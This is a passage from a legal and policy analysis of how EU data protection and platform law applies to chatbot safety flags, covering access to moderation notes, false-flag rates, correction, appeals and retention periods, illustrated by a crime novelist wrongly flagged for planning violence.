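The dispute with X shows that a company may keep the most useful records in an internal log, separate from its ordinary data archive. The Amsterdam District Court ordered X to give Mekić access to personal data and explain the restriction on the account. According to Irion and colleagues, X's ordinary archive contains posts, account details, the advertisements shown to the user and similar material. A separate internal system, called Guano, keeps a chronological log of the actions X has taken on an account, with notes. X supplied an extract from Guano with details such as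 dates blacked out, and the case went to appeal. Irion and colleagues argue that Mekić is entitled in principle to the whole log for that account, including the dates.

AI companies may divide their records in a similar way. ChatGPT and Claude users can download their chats, but there is little public evidence on whether these exports include scores, flags or reviewers' notes. If the company holds such records, an export that omits them does not fully answer an Article 15 request. The novelist should ask for each type of record by name, and for the date and recipient of any disclosure.

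### Teaching offenders and warning suspects

Companies object that offenders can use the answers to avoid detection. A fraudster who learns that one message scored 0.62 and passed, while another scored 0.71 and led to a flag, knows roughly where the threshold is. Someone with fifty accounts could send fifty requests and learn much more.

X made a similar argument about the Guano log. Irion and colleagues accept that some offenders work hard to evade detection, but reply that the log records the results of moderation, not the logic behind it. Mekić's post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and nobody would be surprised to learn that X looks for that word.

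They also note that X rarely acts on suspected breaches of the law. In the Netherlands, it did so 1,506 times between October 2024 and March 2025, compared with about 4.5 million actions under its own rules. This weakens X's claim that it needs secrecy to prevent crime. But about 97% of the actions under X's own rules concerned spam and platform manipulation, where evasion is a serious problem even without a crime.

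The risk grows with the level of detail, as Irion and colleagues acknowledge. An offender would learn more from exact safety scores than from X's log, so a chatbot company has a better argument for withholding some of them. It has no good argument for withholding the statement that the novelist "appears to be planning violence", because that statement would not help anyone avoid the classifier.

When a company provides a copy of a user's data, Article 15(4) protects "the rights and freedoms of others", including other people's privacy and the company's trade secrets. Under Article 23, EU or national law can also restrict access to prevent or investigate crime or to protect other people. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. A company cannot create such a restriction in its terms of use. Dutch law contains one, and X relied on it.

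None of these limits normally allows a company to refuse all disclosure. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected such a refusal in the Uber and Ola cases because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court also rejected the argument that revealing fraud allegations to drivers would undermine the platforms' security.

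Under the CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This procedure spares companies from having to reveal secrets to the person who asks, but the novelist may have to complain or sue before anyone independent looks at the file.

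Irion and colleagues would first ask whether the information is a trade secret. To qualify, it must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A classifier's instructions fit this definition much better than a log about one user, which is of no use to a competitor.

The table applies these limits to a safety file. The outcomes are predictions, since the cases so far concern other kinds of company.

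| Part of the file | Main argument for withholding it | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Many scores together could reveal the threshold | Disclosure, perhaps as a range if the risk is real |
| Note about the user | Trade secret | Disclosure |
| Reviewer's rating | Privacy of staff | Disclosure without the reviewer's name |
| Threshold and model instructions | Evasion and trade secrets | An explanation in words, without exact settings |
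| Details about other people | Their privacy or safety | Removal of those details |
| Referral to the police | Warning a suspect | Temporary secrecy if the law allows it |

A user who learns of a referral might destroy evidence or act sooner. This danger is more serious than that of teaching users to evade detection, but it arises in fewer cases. It justifies keeping the referral secret only while disclosure could still do harm, so a company should reconsider an earlier refusal to disclose it when the user asks again.

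Partial disclosure is difficult because a refusal can itself be a warning. If a company answers "no referral" to most users and refuses to answer the rest, the second group can guess why. Giving everyone the same neutral answer would avoid this, but the company would need a clear basis in national law to do so, and the novelist would be left wondering whether the police have their name.

UK law lets a company withhold data to the extent that disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, so the company has to consider each part of the file. Under California's Opinion 20-303, a company could not withhold the note merely by claiming a trade secret. In Canada, if someone asks whether a business has reported them to a federal body such as the national police, the business must consult that body before answering. If the body objects, for example to protect an investigation,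 the business must refuse the request and keep the objection secret.

### Abusive requests and the Digital Omnibus

A company can also refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release on the Brillen Rottler ruling, explains when this rule can apply to a person's first request. In that case, a man in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data thirteen days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician cited reports that he did this to many companies.

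The court held that even a first request can be abusive, but the company must show that the person made it to create an artificial claim for compensation and not to check how the company used their data. A history of making many requests and then claiming compensation can count as evidence. Under this ruling, a request from the novelist, who used the chatbot to write a book and wants to know why the company closed the account, should not count as abusive.

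Requesting a file for a lawsuit is not in itself abuse under current law. The CJEU held in 2023 that a patient could obtain medical records to prepare a claim against a dentist. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would weaken this protection by letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposal to the Uber and Ola cases. The study concluded that similar drivers could find it harder to get their data, because a platform could argue that they were gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

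A chatbot company could likewise argue that the novelist was preparing a contract claim. That argument should fail, because a central purpose of data protection is to let people check whether damaging statements about them are true, whatever they do with the answer. But the novelist might have to go to court to prove it. The Commission also wanted to treat overly broad requests as excessive, which would be hard on users who cannot name the records they want because they have never seen their file.

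The Council of the EU removed both ideas from its compromise text of 21 May 2026. Its version lets a company refuse a request if it can demonstrate an "abusive intention", which is closer to Brillen Rottler. However, the preamble adds using the right with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure as an example of abuse. If that example remains after the negotiations, a company might cite it against a banned user who asks for their file during a lawsuit, even though looking for evidence is a normal part of bringing a claim.

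## How accurate the judgments are and how a user can contest them

The crime novelist now has a copy of the note and wants to show that it is wrong. How often such notes are wrong depends partly on the model's quality and partly on how rare real danger is among users.

### Rare dangers and false flags

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. A classifier flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which makes 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers then confirm 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true flags and 1,000 false ones, so roughly 8% of the confirmed flags are correct.

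Even when the classifier is accurate and the reviewers are careful, false flags outnumber true ones. Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate wrongly flags many people. A user with a confirmed flag is still about 80,000 times as likely as the average user to be planning violence, which is a good reason to look more closely but not to treat the user as an attacker.

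The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 1,000 dangerous users instead of 100, about 46% of confirmed flags would be right. With 100 dangerous users, but with reviewers confirming 5% of the false flags instead of 1%, fewer than 2% of confirmed flags would be right. Reviewers could easily confirm that many false flags if they read the model's note before the chat, as the novelist's reviewer probably did.

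### What researchers have measured

Public evidence on how well models detect planned violence is scarce, so the best guide is research on similar judgments. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues tested a model that flags suicidal thoughts and self-injury in real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. In a blinded review, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such content in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five others, so about 55% of its flags were correct.

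This result depends heavily on the setting. One in 100 of these conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, presumably because people use Ash for mental health support. The model wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the rest. At the same error rate on a general chatbot, where perhaps one conversation in 10,000 involved such content, only about 1% of its flags would be right. The test also included very few true cases, so the real detection rate could be as low as 54%.

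Stamatis and colleagues also ran the model on 20,000 conversations. Clinicians read the 344 conversations that the model flagged and Ash's regular safety classifier did not, and found no risk in 264 of them. The share of false alarms depended heavily on the threshold. In the September 2025 sample, a conversation went to clinicians if the model flagged it in one of four runs, and 84% of these flags were false alarms. In December, the threshold was three of four runs, and 49% were false alarms.

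The other 80 conversations did involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so the regular classifier had missed real cases. One user wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which did not trigger the classifier. Stamatis and three co-authors work for Slingshot AI, Ash's developer, which has an interest in good results, though the false-alarm figures do not make the product look good.

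Models differ widely in accuracy on harder material. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) asked 20 models to label each of 2,123 real conversations with the companion chatbot Replika as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%, and models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless chats. Some models mistook role-play for aggression.

The test probably exaggerates how often models would wrongly flag everyday chats. The researchers selected conversations that at least four of six smaller models had already flagged, so most of those models had wrongly flagged every harmless chat in the set. But the labels may make the models look more accurate than they are, because one person set the final labels after seeing the models' answers. Before that, this person agreed only moderately with the models' most common answer, at 0.59 on a scale where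 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Simpler tools also make mistakes with fiction. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), word lists meant to find users' hostility towards chatbots were right only about 40% of the time. The study counted quotations, fiction, role-play and translation requests as false positives. A modern classifier should do much better than a word list, but it could make the same mistake with the novelist's chat.

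An average error rate can hide much higher rates for certain users. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes a test on 76 innocent conversations written to open like scams. The detector wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%), including two of the ten that began with a wrong number. Crime writers may also be wrongly flagged more often than other users. If 2% of users write crime fiction, and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of them but makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is 0.1%. OpenAI's average factuality score for safety summaries, 4.34 out of 5, doesn't show whether accuracy differs between groups of users.

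All these tests compare a model's answer with a judgment about the text, not with what the user later did. For planned violence, testing against later behavior would be very hard, because an attack may fail to happen for many reasons, including the company's own intervention.

### Differences between dialects

Error rates can also depend on how people write. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators' safety filters, cites earlier research in which text moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive. This can happen when a classifier learns to associate certain word forms with abuse, whatever the writer means. The audit also cites studies in which harmful requests got past models' safeguards after translation into languages with little training data. Classifiers trained mainly on standard English may therefore flag some groups too often and miss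 real danger in others.

Racial bias can persist after names and stated race are removed from a chat, because models also respond to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models gave fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when a text mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was stronger in more recent models trained with human feedback.

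That training may be part of the cause. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English. Because the study tested judgments of quality rather than safety flags, it shows only that the bias could enter at this stage. Chatbot companies would need to publish false-flag rates by dialect and language to show whether their safety inferences have the same bias, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to do so.

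### What "accurate" means for a prediction

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve.

The novelist reads the note "appears to be planning violence" as a claim about their plans, and that claim is false. The company could defend the note as an accurate record of what the model wrote, or as an estimate, since a forecast of a 70% chance of rain isn't false just because the day stays dry.

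The best guide to choosing between these readings is the purpose of the data. The CJEU applied this test to exam answers in Nowak and again in Deldits in March 2025 (CJEU, 2025). According to the press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 by relying on their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum register recorded VP as female. The authority refused VP's later request for a correction because VP had not proved they had undergone surgery.

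The court held that an authority must correct data on gender identity if they are inaccurate. TGEU, a network of trans rights organisations, stressed the court's point that if the data in the register were collected to identify VP, the relevant fact was the gender VP lived in when the authority made the entry, not the one assigned at birth.

By the same reasoning, the accuracy of the novelist's note depends on why the company keeps it. The company uses the note to decide whether the novelist may have an account, so the note should reflect the novelist's real intentions. It doesn't, so it is inaccurate. If the company kept a separate copy only to study its model's mistakes, that copy would be accurate, because it correctly records what the model wrote.

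A prediction is harder to disprove. If the note read "may become violent within a year", the novelist could produce nothing today to show that it was false. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling give the example of a medical practice that puts a patient in a high-risk group for heart disease. If the patient never falls ill, the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it states only a probability. The regulators concluded that the patient could still add a statement to the file, for instance with results from a better test.

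### Correcting, annotating or erasing the note

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. Which right suits the novelist depends on whether the record is inaccurate or incomplete.

The note about planning violence should be open to correction, since it describes a present intention the user does not have. The company could replace it with a statement that the user was writing a novel and the flag was a mistake. Custers and Vrabec concluded that the right of correction doesn't cover inferred data, but Deldits makes that view harder to defend, at least for factual inferences that a person can disprove. However, Deldits concerned an official register, and the CJEU has not yet ruled on the correction of a model's inference.

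The score of 0.87 may correctly measure a violent text, so the novelist has little to correct. But the score is incomplete if the company uses it to judge the novelist, and the natural remedy is to add a note that the text was fiction.

A reviewer who later reads an annotated file sees an accusation followed by the accused user's denial, and may believe the accusation. Erasure avoids this, and Article 17 requires it if the company had no right to process the data or no longer needs them. But if the file is erased and the novelist's next chapter sets off the same classifier, the next reviewer won't know that somebody already investigated and found a novel. The most useful outcome may be a short record that clears the novelist and leaves out the original accusation.

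Under Deldits, the company may ask for "relevant and sufficient" evidence, but only what it can reasonably require. Hungary could not require proof of surgery, partly because that practice violated the rights to bodily integrity and private life. The novelist could send a draft chapter or emails from an editor. Many innocent users have nothing similar to send, because no document can prove that they weren't planning anything. A company that required a psychiatrist's certificate for every correction would probably be asking for too much.

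Article 18 lets the novelist demand that the company stop using a disputed note for most purposes while it checks the note. The company may still use it to protect another person's rights, which could cover a credible threat to an identifiable victim. After a correction or erasure, Article 19 requires the company to inform everyone who received the data, such as a friend or relative who got a mistaken alert, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

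A favourable CJEU judgment doesn't guarantee that a national court will apply it. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, criticised Hungary's highest court for refusing a gender correction even after the CJEU's judgment in Deldits.

### Canada's findings on ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators published the *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It examines how OpenAI handles corrections to what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated about people, but does not cover safety flags.

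When someone asked OpenAI to correct false information in ChatGPT's answers, the company first checked that the information was about that person. If it could not fix the error for technical reasons, it put the person's details on a blocklist to keep them out of answers. The regulators accepted this as a pragmatic effort but found gaps, most notably when OpenAI could not verify that the information related to the person asking, as can happen with common names. OpenAI also explained that it could not feasibly remove particular facts from a trained model.

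The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rules, partly because it had not assessed how accurate the models were about individuals. All four regulators found its arrangements for access, correction and deletion inadequate. They also found that ChatGPT's export tool did not always provide all the personal information that OpenAI held about a user. OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings but promised that within six months it would make exports easier to use and tell people how to challenge the accuracy or completeness of what they receive.

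According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved, while the British Columbia and Alberta regulators considered it unresolved because of their provinces' stricter consent rules. Quebec's regulator considered the individual rights issue conditionally resolved and made no finding on accuracy.

The technical difficulty of correcting ChatGPT's answers would be a poor excuse for OpenAI's failing to correct a safety note. A model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical settings, but a note is text stored with an account, which the company can edit. It can also usually verify the user's identity by asking them to log in.

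Under Canada's federal law, if a business and a user can't settle a dispute, the business must record the substance of the user's challenge and, where appropriate, tell third parties who have the information that it is disputed. In California, consumers can ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, and the business may delete it instead if deletion does not harm the consumer. The UK has kept the GDPR's right of correction.

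### A right to reasonable inferences

Correction begins only after a company has made its judgment. In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would also require companies to justify "high-risk" inferences before using them. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it supports important decisions but is hard to verify because it is a prediction or an opinion. The novelist's note meets all of these criteria.

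A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. If the inference still seemed unreasonable, the person could challenge it afterwards.

For the note about the novelist, the company would need to explain why a fictional scene is evidence of the writer's plans. It would also have to disclose how often its model is right when it makes such a claim. A figure like 8% would be hard to reconcile with the note's confident wording.

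Wachter and Mittelstadt saw a gap in the law because the CJEU had held that data protection law was not meant to ensure that decisions are accurate. People could control what data a company collected about them but had little control over how the company evaluated it. To contest an evaluation, they had to look for a remedy in the law of the relevant field, such as the rules on exams or residence permits. The gap is more serious for chatbot users whom a company suspects of violence, because no such field of law exists for them.

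"Reasonable" is a vague standard for the proposed right, and somebody would have to decide which data are an acceptable basis for judging a person. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledged that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. In safety review, a detailed justification could also help offenders evade detection.

Part of the right may be unnecessary, because the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and an impact assessment for high-risk profiling. But users have no general right to see that assessment or challenge its conclusions.

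An inference can also be reasonable for one use and unreasonable for another. An 8% chance of a real attack is enough to justify asking a second person to read the chat, but not a ban, let alone a permanent note that the user seems to be planning violence. The proposal can deal with this if the company has to justify each use separately, but a single approval for "safety purposes" would be nearly worthless.

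The CJEU has since partly closed the gap with its rulings in OT on sensitive inferences, SCHUFA on scores and Dun & Bradstreet Austria on explanations. In SCHUFA, the court also came close to meeting the demand for statistical reliability. It relied on the GDPR's preamble to hold that a national law authorising automated decisions must require companies to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

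These gains mostly concern decisions under Article 22, so they help little when a human reviewer has played a meaningful part in a ban. Deldits helps a user who can prove that a statement is false, but it does not require a company to show in advance that its inferences are usually true. Users still have no general right to have inferences justified before they are used, which was the main idea of the 2019 proposal.

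### Objection and human review

Unlike a request for correction, an objection under Article 21 does not require the novelist to prove that the note is false. They only have to give reasons related to their own situation, such as writing crime fiction for a living. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it can answer that protecting possible victims is a compelling ground to continue processing the note, but it should have to explain why the note still serves that aim after the novelist has accounted for the chat.

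Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a user whom software lawfully banned demand that a person look at the case. Oddly, the GDPR gives no right to a second reviewer when a competent reviewer bans a user by mistake, though that user can still seek a correction or object.

If the company refuses, the novelist can complain to a data protection regulator or sue. A court can order the company to correct or erase the note and can award compensation for harm, including distress. For someone who only wants their account back, the company's own appeals process will usually be quicker.

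### Appeals to the company

OpenAI's policy is that it "may" notify users of the reasons for a measure and "may" reassess the case if they appeal, so it guarantees neither. It does commit to reversing the measure if an appeal succeeds.

Some appeals succeed. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news outlet, mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher had been reverse engineering software (taking it apart to learn how it works). OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologised and explained that it had never banned reverse engineering. As with the novelist, the activity looked suspicious but broke no rule.

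Other users have no further recourse after losing an appeal. In mid-2026, OpenAI suspended many accounts at once and later reported the problem as resolved. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Madbaron (2026) reported appealing immediately and losing, while people who had waited got their accounts back. A support representative replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually. The representative also confirmed that support staff could not reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review.

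The exchange doesn't show whether the ban was justified, but the rule about final decisions is a problem either way, because new evidence can emerge after an appeal, such as a fault that affected thousands of accounts. The GDPR's rights of correction and objection don't expire when a company calls its decision final, so an EU user in this position could send the same evidence to the company's privacy team.

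Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table combines an archived Anthropic report for late 2024, figures for late 2025 that the campaign group No AI Lockout copied from the company's site, and Anthropic's latest figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | About 4% |
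| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11% |

In each period, only about one banned account in 30 led to an appeal, so the last column doesn't show how many bans were wrong. Spammers with thousands of accounts may not bother to appeal, but innocent users may also give up or never learn why they lost access. The totals include bans for any reason, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic does not list bans for suspected violence separately.

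Successful appeals may have jumped in 2026 because Anthropic made more mistakes while banning nearly eight times as many accounts, or because it reviewed appeals more carefully. The published figures fit both explanations, and there may be others. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no comparable worldwide totals, though it links to the company's reports under EU law.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

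The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, has more detailed rules than the GDPR for people who lose an account. The rules that apply depend on the type of service.

| Type of service | Main rule for users who lose access |
|---|---|
| Hosting service, which stores information at users' request | The company must give a statement of reasons, including the facts, the rule broken and any use of automation |
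| Online platform, which also spreads users' information to the public | Users can also complain to the company free of charge for at least six months, and then go to an outside dispute body |
| Search engine | No equivalent right to a statement of reasons, a complaint or an outside dispute body |

Very small companies are exempt from the complaint rules. Where the rules apply, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the company may not leave those decisions entirely to software. Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, these requirements apply even if a person made the original decision.

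ChatGPT is now in the last row of the table because the European Commission has classified it as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page lists about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. That could push the company to examine wrongful bans as a general problem, but it doesn't give the novelist a right to complain about an individual ban.

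It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many chats involve no web search, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. It is not yet known whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

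The novelist's best argument under the Act is that a chatbot is also a hosting service, because it stores users' prompts and files at their request. If a court agreed, the company would have to give the novelist a statement of reasons for the ban. The argument for a right to file a formal complaint is weaker, because a private chat does not spread anything to the public. A user who publishes a custom chatbot in OpenAI's catalogue has a better case if OpenAI removes the chatbot or closes the account because of it.

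OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ordinary ChatGPT interface among the services it covers. It states that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaint system, but does not specify which ones. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai but does not list them. Because the reports leave unclear how far the Act applies, a banned user can reasonably cite it in an appeal to either company, without relying on it alone.

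### Complaints and outside dispute bodies

*DSA appeals*, an analysis on a personal website, found that other online services fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. The data come mostly from TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Google, and companies define complaints differently. The rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 11% because it includes disputes about single posts.

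Users of online platforms can also take disputes to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. One such body for social media, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes from November 2024 to August 2025, of which more than 3,300 fell within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). It made over 1,500 decisions, and more than three quarters went against the platform.

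That share overstates how often an independent reader would find the platform wrong, because Appeals Centre Europe can decide in the user's favour by default when a platform fails to supply the content. This often happens with closed accounts. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre complains that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide what it needs for an independent review in the vast majority of suspension cases.

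A chatbot company would have another reason to hold back, because the evidence is private conversations. The user can partly solve this by supplying the chats. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose personal Claude accounts it has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. The novelist could then give an outside reader the whole chat, but the reader would also need the company's note to see how the model had interpreted it.

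## How long scores and notes are kept

A company may keep its judgment of a chat for several years after deleting the chat. The crime novelist can ask an outsider to compare the company's note with the chat only while a copy of the chat exists.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal accounts. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same two periods for business customers. Anthropic does not say whether these periods become shorter if a reviewer dismisses the flag.

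Under its older statement, Anthropic kept scores from all its products for seven years, whether or not it had flagged the chat. It has since narrowed the rule for scores, but it now keeps business customers' text longer than before, when it kept suspicious prompts for only 90 days.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also gives a 30-day retention period for chats that users delete, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's European privacy policy adds that the company may keep content or accounts it has banned, but does not specify for how long.

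According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some chats to improve the product and deal with violations. Google keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It says the deletion doesn't remove them because it disconnects chats from the account before outside reviewers see them.

| Company | Record | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flagged chat | Up to 2 years |
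| Anthropic | Scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic | Unflagged business prompts and answers, covered models | 30 days |
| OpenAI | Banned content or account | None given |
| OpenAI | Safety summary | "A limited time" |
| Google | Chat that a person has reviewed | Up to 3 years |
| Google | Temporary chat, or chat with activity saving off | 72 hours, longer if the user sends feedback |

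Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for covered models, its most capable ones, to detect attacks that show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. After 30 days the company deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* instead describes the first exception as data "subject to a safety investigation". The difference matters to customers because a classifier can flag data instantly, while an investigation suggests that somebody has looked at the case.

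None of these rules clearly covers a written note such as "appears to be planning violence". Anthropic sets periods for inputs, outputs and scores, and a note about a user is not obviously any of the three. The GDPR requires companies to tell users how long they will keep personal data or, if that is impossible, how they decide. OpenAI says it considers its purpose for using the data, the amount and sensitivity of the information, the risk of harm from unauthorised use, and legal requirements. Almost any company could list the same factors, and a user can't tell from them whether a safety summary is kept for a week or a year. A user can make an access request to ask how long a particular note will be kept.

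### Year three

Suppose the novelist's company keeps records for Anthropic's maximum periods. It deletes the chat after two years and the score after seven, so for five years it keeps a judgment about a text it has deleted.

In year three, the novelist asks for the account back. A reviewer opens the file and finds only a violence score of 0.87 and a record of the ban. Without the chat, the reviewer can't see that the attack was a scene in a book. The company also can't rerun its model on the chat with one sentence changed, which would have been a good way to explain the decision. If the company has since replaced the classifier, nobody can say what score the same chat would get today.

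The novelist may have exported the chat in time. But unless the company kept a digital fingerprint of the original, it has nothing to compare the export with and could reasonably wonder whether the novelist had edited it. If the novelist had allowed training on their chats, a copy might survive in Anthropic's training data, which the company keeps for up to five years. That copy would be hard to find because it is no longer linked to the novelist's identity.

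Article 18 of the GDPR lets users who need a chat for a legal claim require the company to keep it, even if the company no longer needs it. The company must then store the chat but can't use it for most other purposes. Users have to ask before the chat is deleted, so this only helps those who know about the flag and the deadline.

### Reasons for keeping the score longer

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. It may keep the data longer if it does so solely for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, with safeguards. The company must be able to show that it complies, so if it keeps scores for seven years, it needs a reason for that length of time as well as for keeping scores at all.

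Catching repeat offenders is a good reason to keep some data. A company that bans a fraudster wants to recognise them if they return, and several attempts over a few years may reveal a pattern. To do this, the company needs an identifier, such as a phone number, and a record of the confirmed violation. The classifier's score adds little once a reviewer has decided the case. Keeping data for seven years is also easier to defend for organised fraud than for one ambiguous chat about an attack.

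Legal claims could explain the seven-year period. In Ireland, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have their European controllers, people usually have six years to sue over a contract. Seven years would cover that, although Anthropic gives no reason for the figure in its retention rules. But the text is much better evidence than the score, so a company preparing to defend a ban in court should want to keep both.

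Engineers may also want old scores to audit a classifier. Without knowing which user each score belongs to, they can compare scores from different years to see whether the classifier has become stricter. They need the text that was scored if they want to check whether the scores were right.

The best argument for deleting a chat before its score is privacy. A chat may reveal a user's illnesses, family quarrels and fears, while a score reveals almost none of this, so deleting the chat early limits the damage from a leak or a curious employee. This is a sound reason to delete the chat, but it doesn't show that the company needs to keep the score under the novelist's name for another five years.

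### Accuracy and erasure

Once the text is gone, the company can neither confirm nor correct a score that the novelist disputes, so erasing the score looks like the only reasonable step left under the accuracy principle. No CJEU ruling settles this point.

A note that was right when the model wrote it can also become misleading. "Appears to be planning violence" is in the present tense, so a reviewer who reads it in year six could think the user is still planning an attack, even if the user gave up the idea years earlier. A date on the note would help, but the reviewer still wouldn't know what had happened since.

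The right to erasure in Article 17 also applies after a successful objection. Its exceptions cover freedom of expression, duties under EU or national law, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Article 17 has no general exception for safety or for enforcing a company's own rules. A company that wants to keep a score for those purposes must show that it still needs the score and, if the novelist objects, that its reasons outweigh theirs.

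### The second SCHUFA judgment

The closest ruling on how long a company may keep a damaging record concerns insolvency. German courts had released two people, UF and AB, from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register showed these decisions for six months. The credit agency SCHUFA copied them and kept them for three years, as the industry's code of conduct allowed. UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete the entries, but it refused, and the regulator in Hesse sided with the agency.

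The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, held that legitimate interests could not justify the credit agency SCHUFA keeping entries from the public insolvency register after the register had deleted them. Lenders treat a discharge from debt as a negative factor, although its purpose is to let people re-enter economic life. German lawmakers had also limited the register's entries to six months, and in doing so had decided when the person's interests begin to outweigh the public's. The regulator had approved the industry code on keeping such data, but a code cannot relax the GDPR's conditions.

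Some of the court's reasoning applies to safety scores. It held that the longer an agency stores such data, the more it affects the person and the stricter the requirements for keeping it. If someone objects, the company must prove it has overriding grounds. The CJEU also held that courts can fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint. If the Irish regulator rejected the novelist's complaint, a judge could therefore examine the facts as well as whether the regulator had followed its procedure.

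The comparison fails mainly because no law sets a period for keeping chatbot logs. SCHUFA lost because it kept its copy of a record longer than the period lawmakers had set for the original. Here the company chooses how long to keep both the log and the score, so the novelist can't point to a decision by lawmakers that two years is long enough. The score is also a judgment about the log, not a copy of it. And a bad credit record can stop someone from renting a flat, whereas a safety score that stays inside one company usually affects the user's access to only one service.

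In another respect the novelist has a better case than UF and AB, because the novelist is complaining about a judgment that was wrong from the start. The court protected UF and AB from information that was accurate but had become too old.

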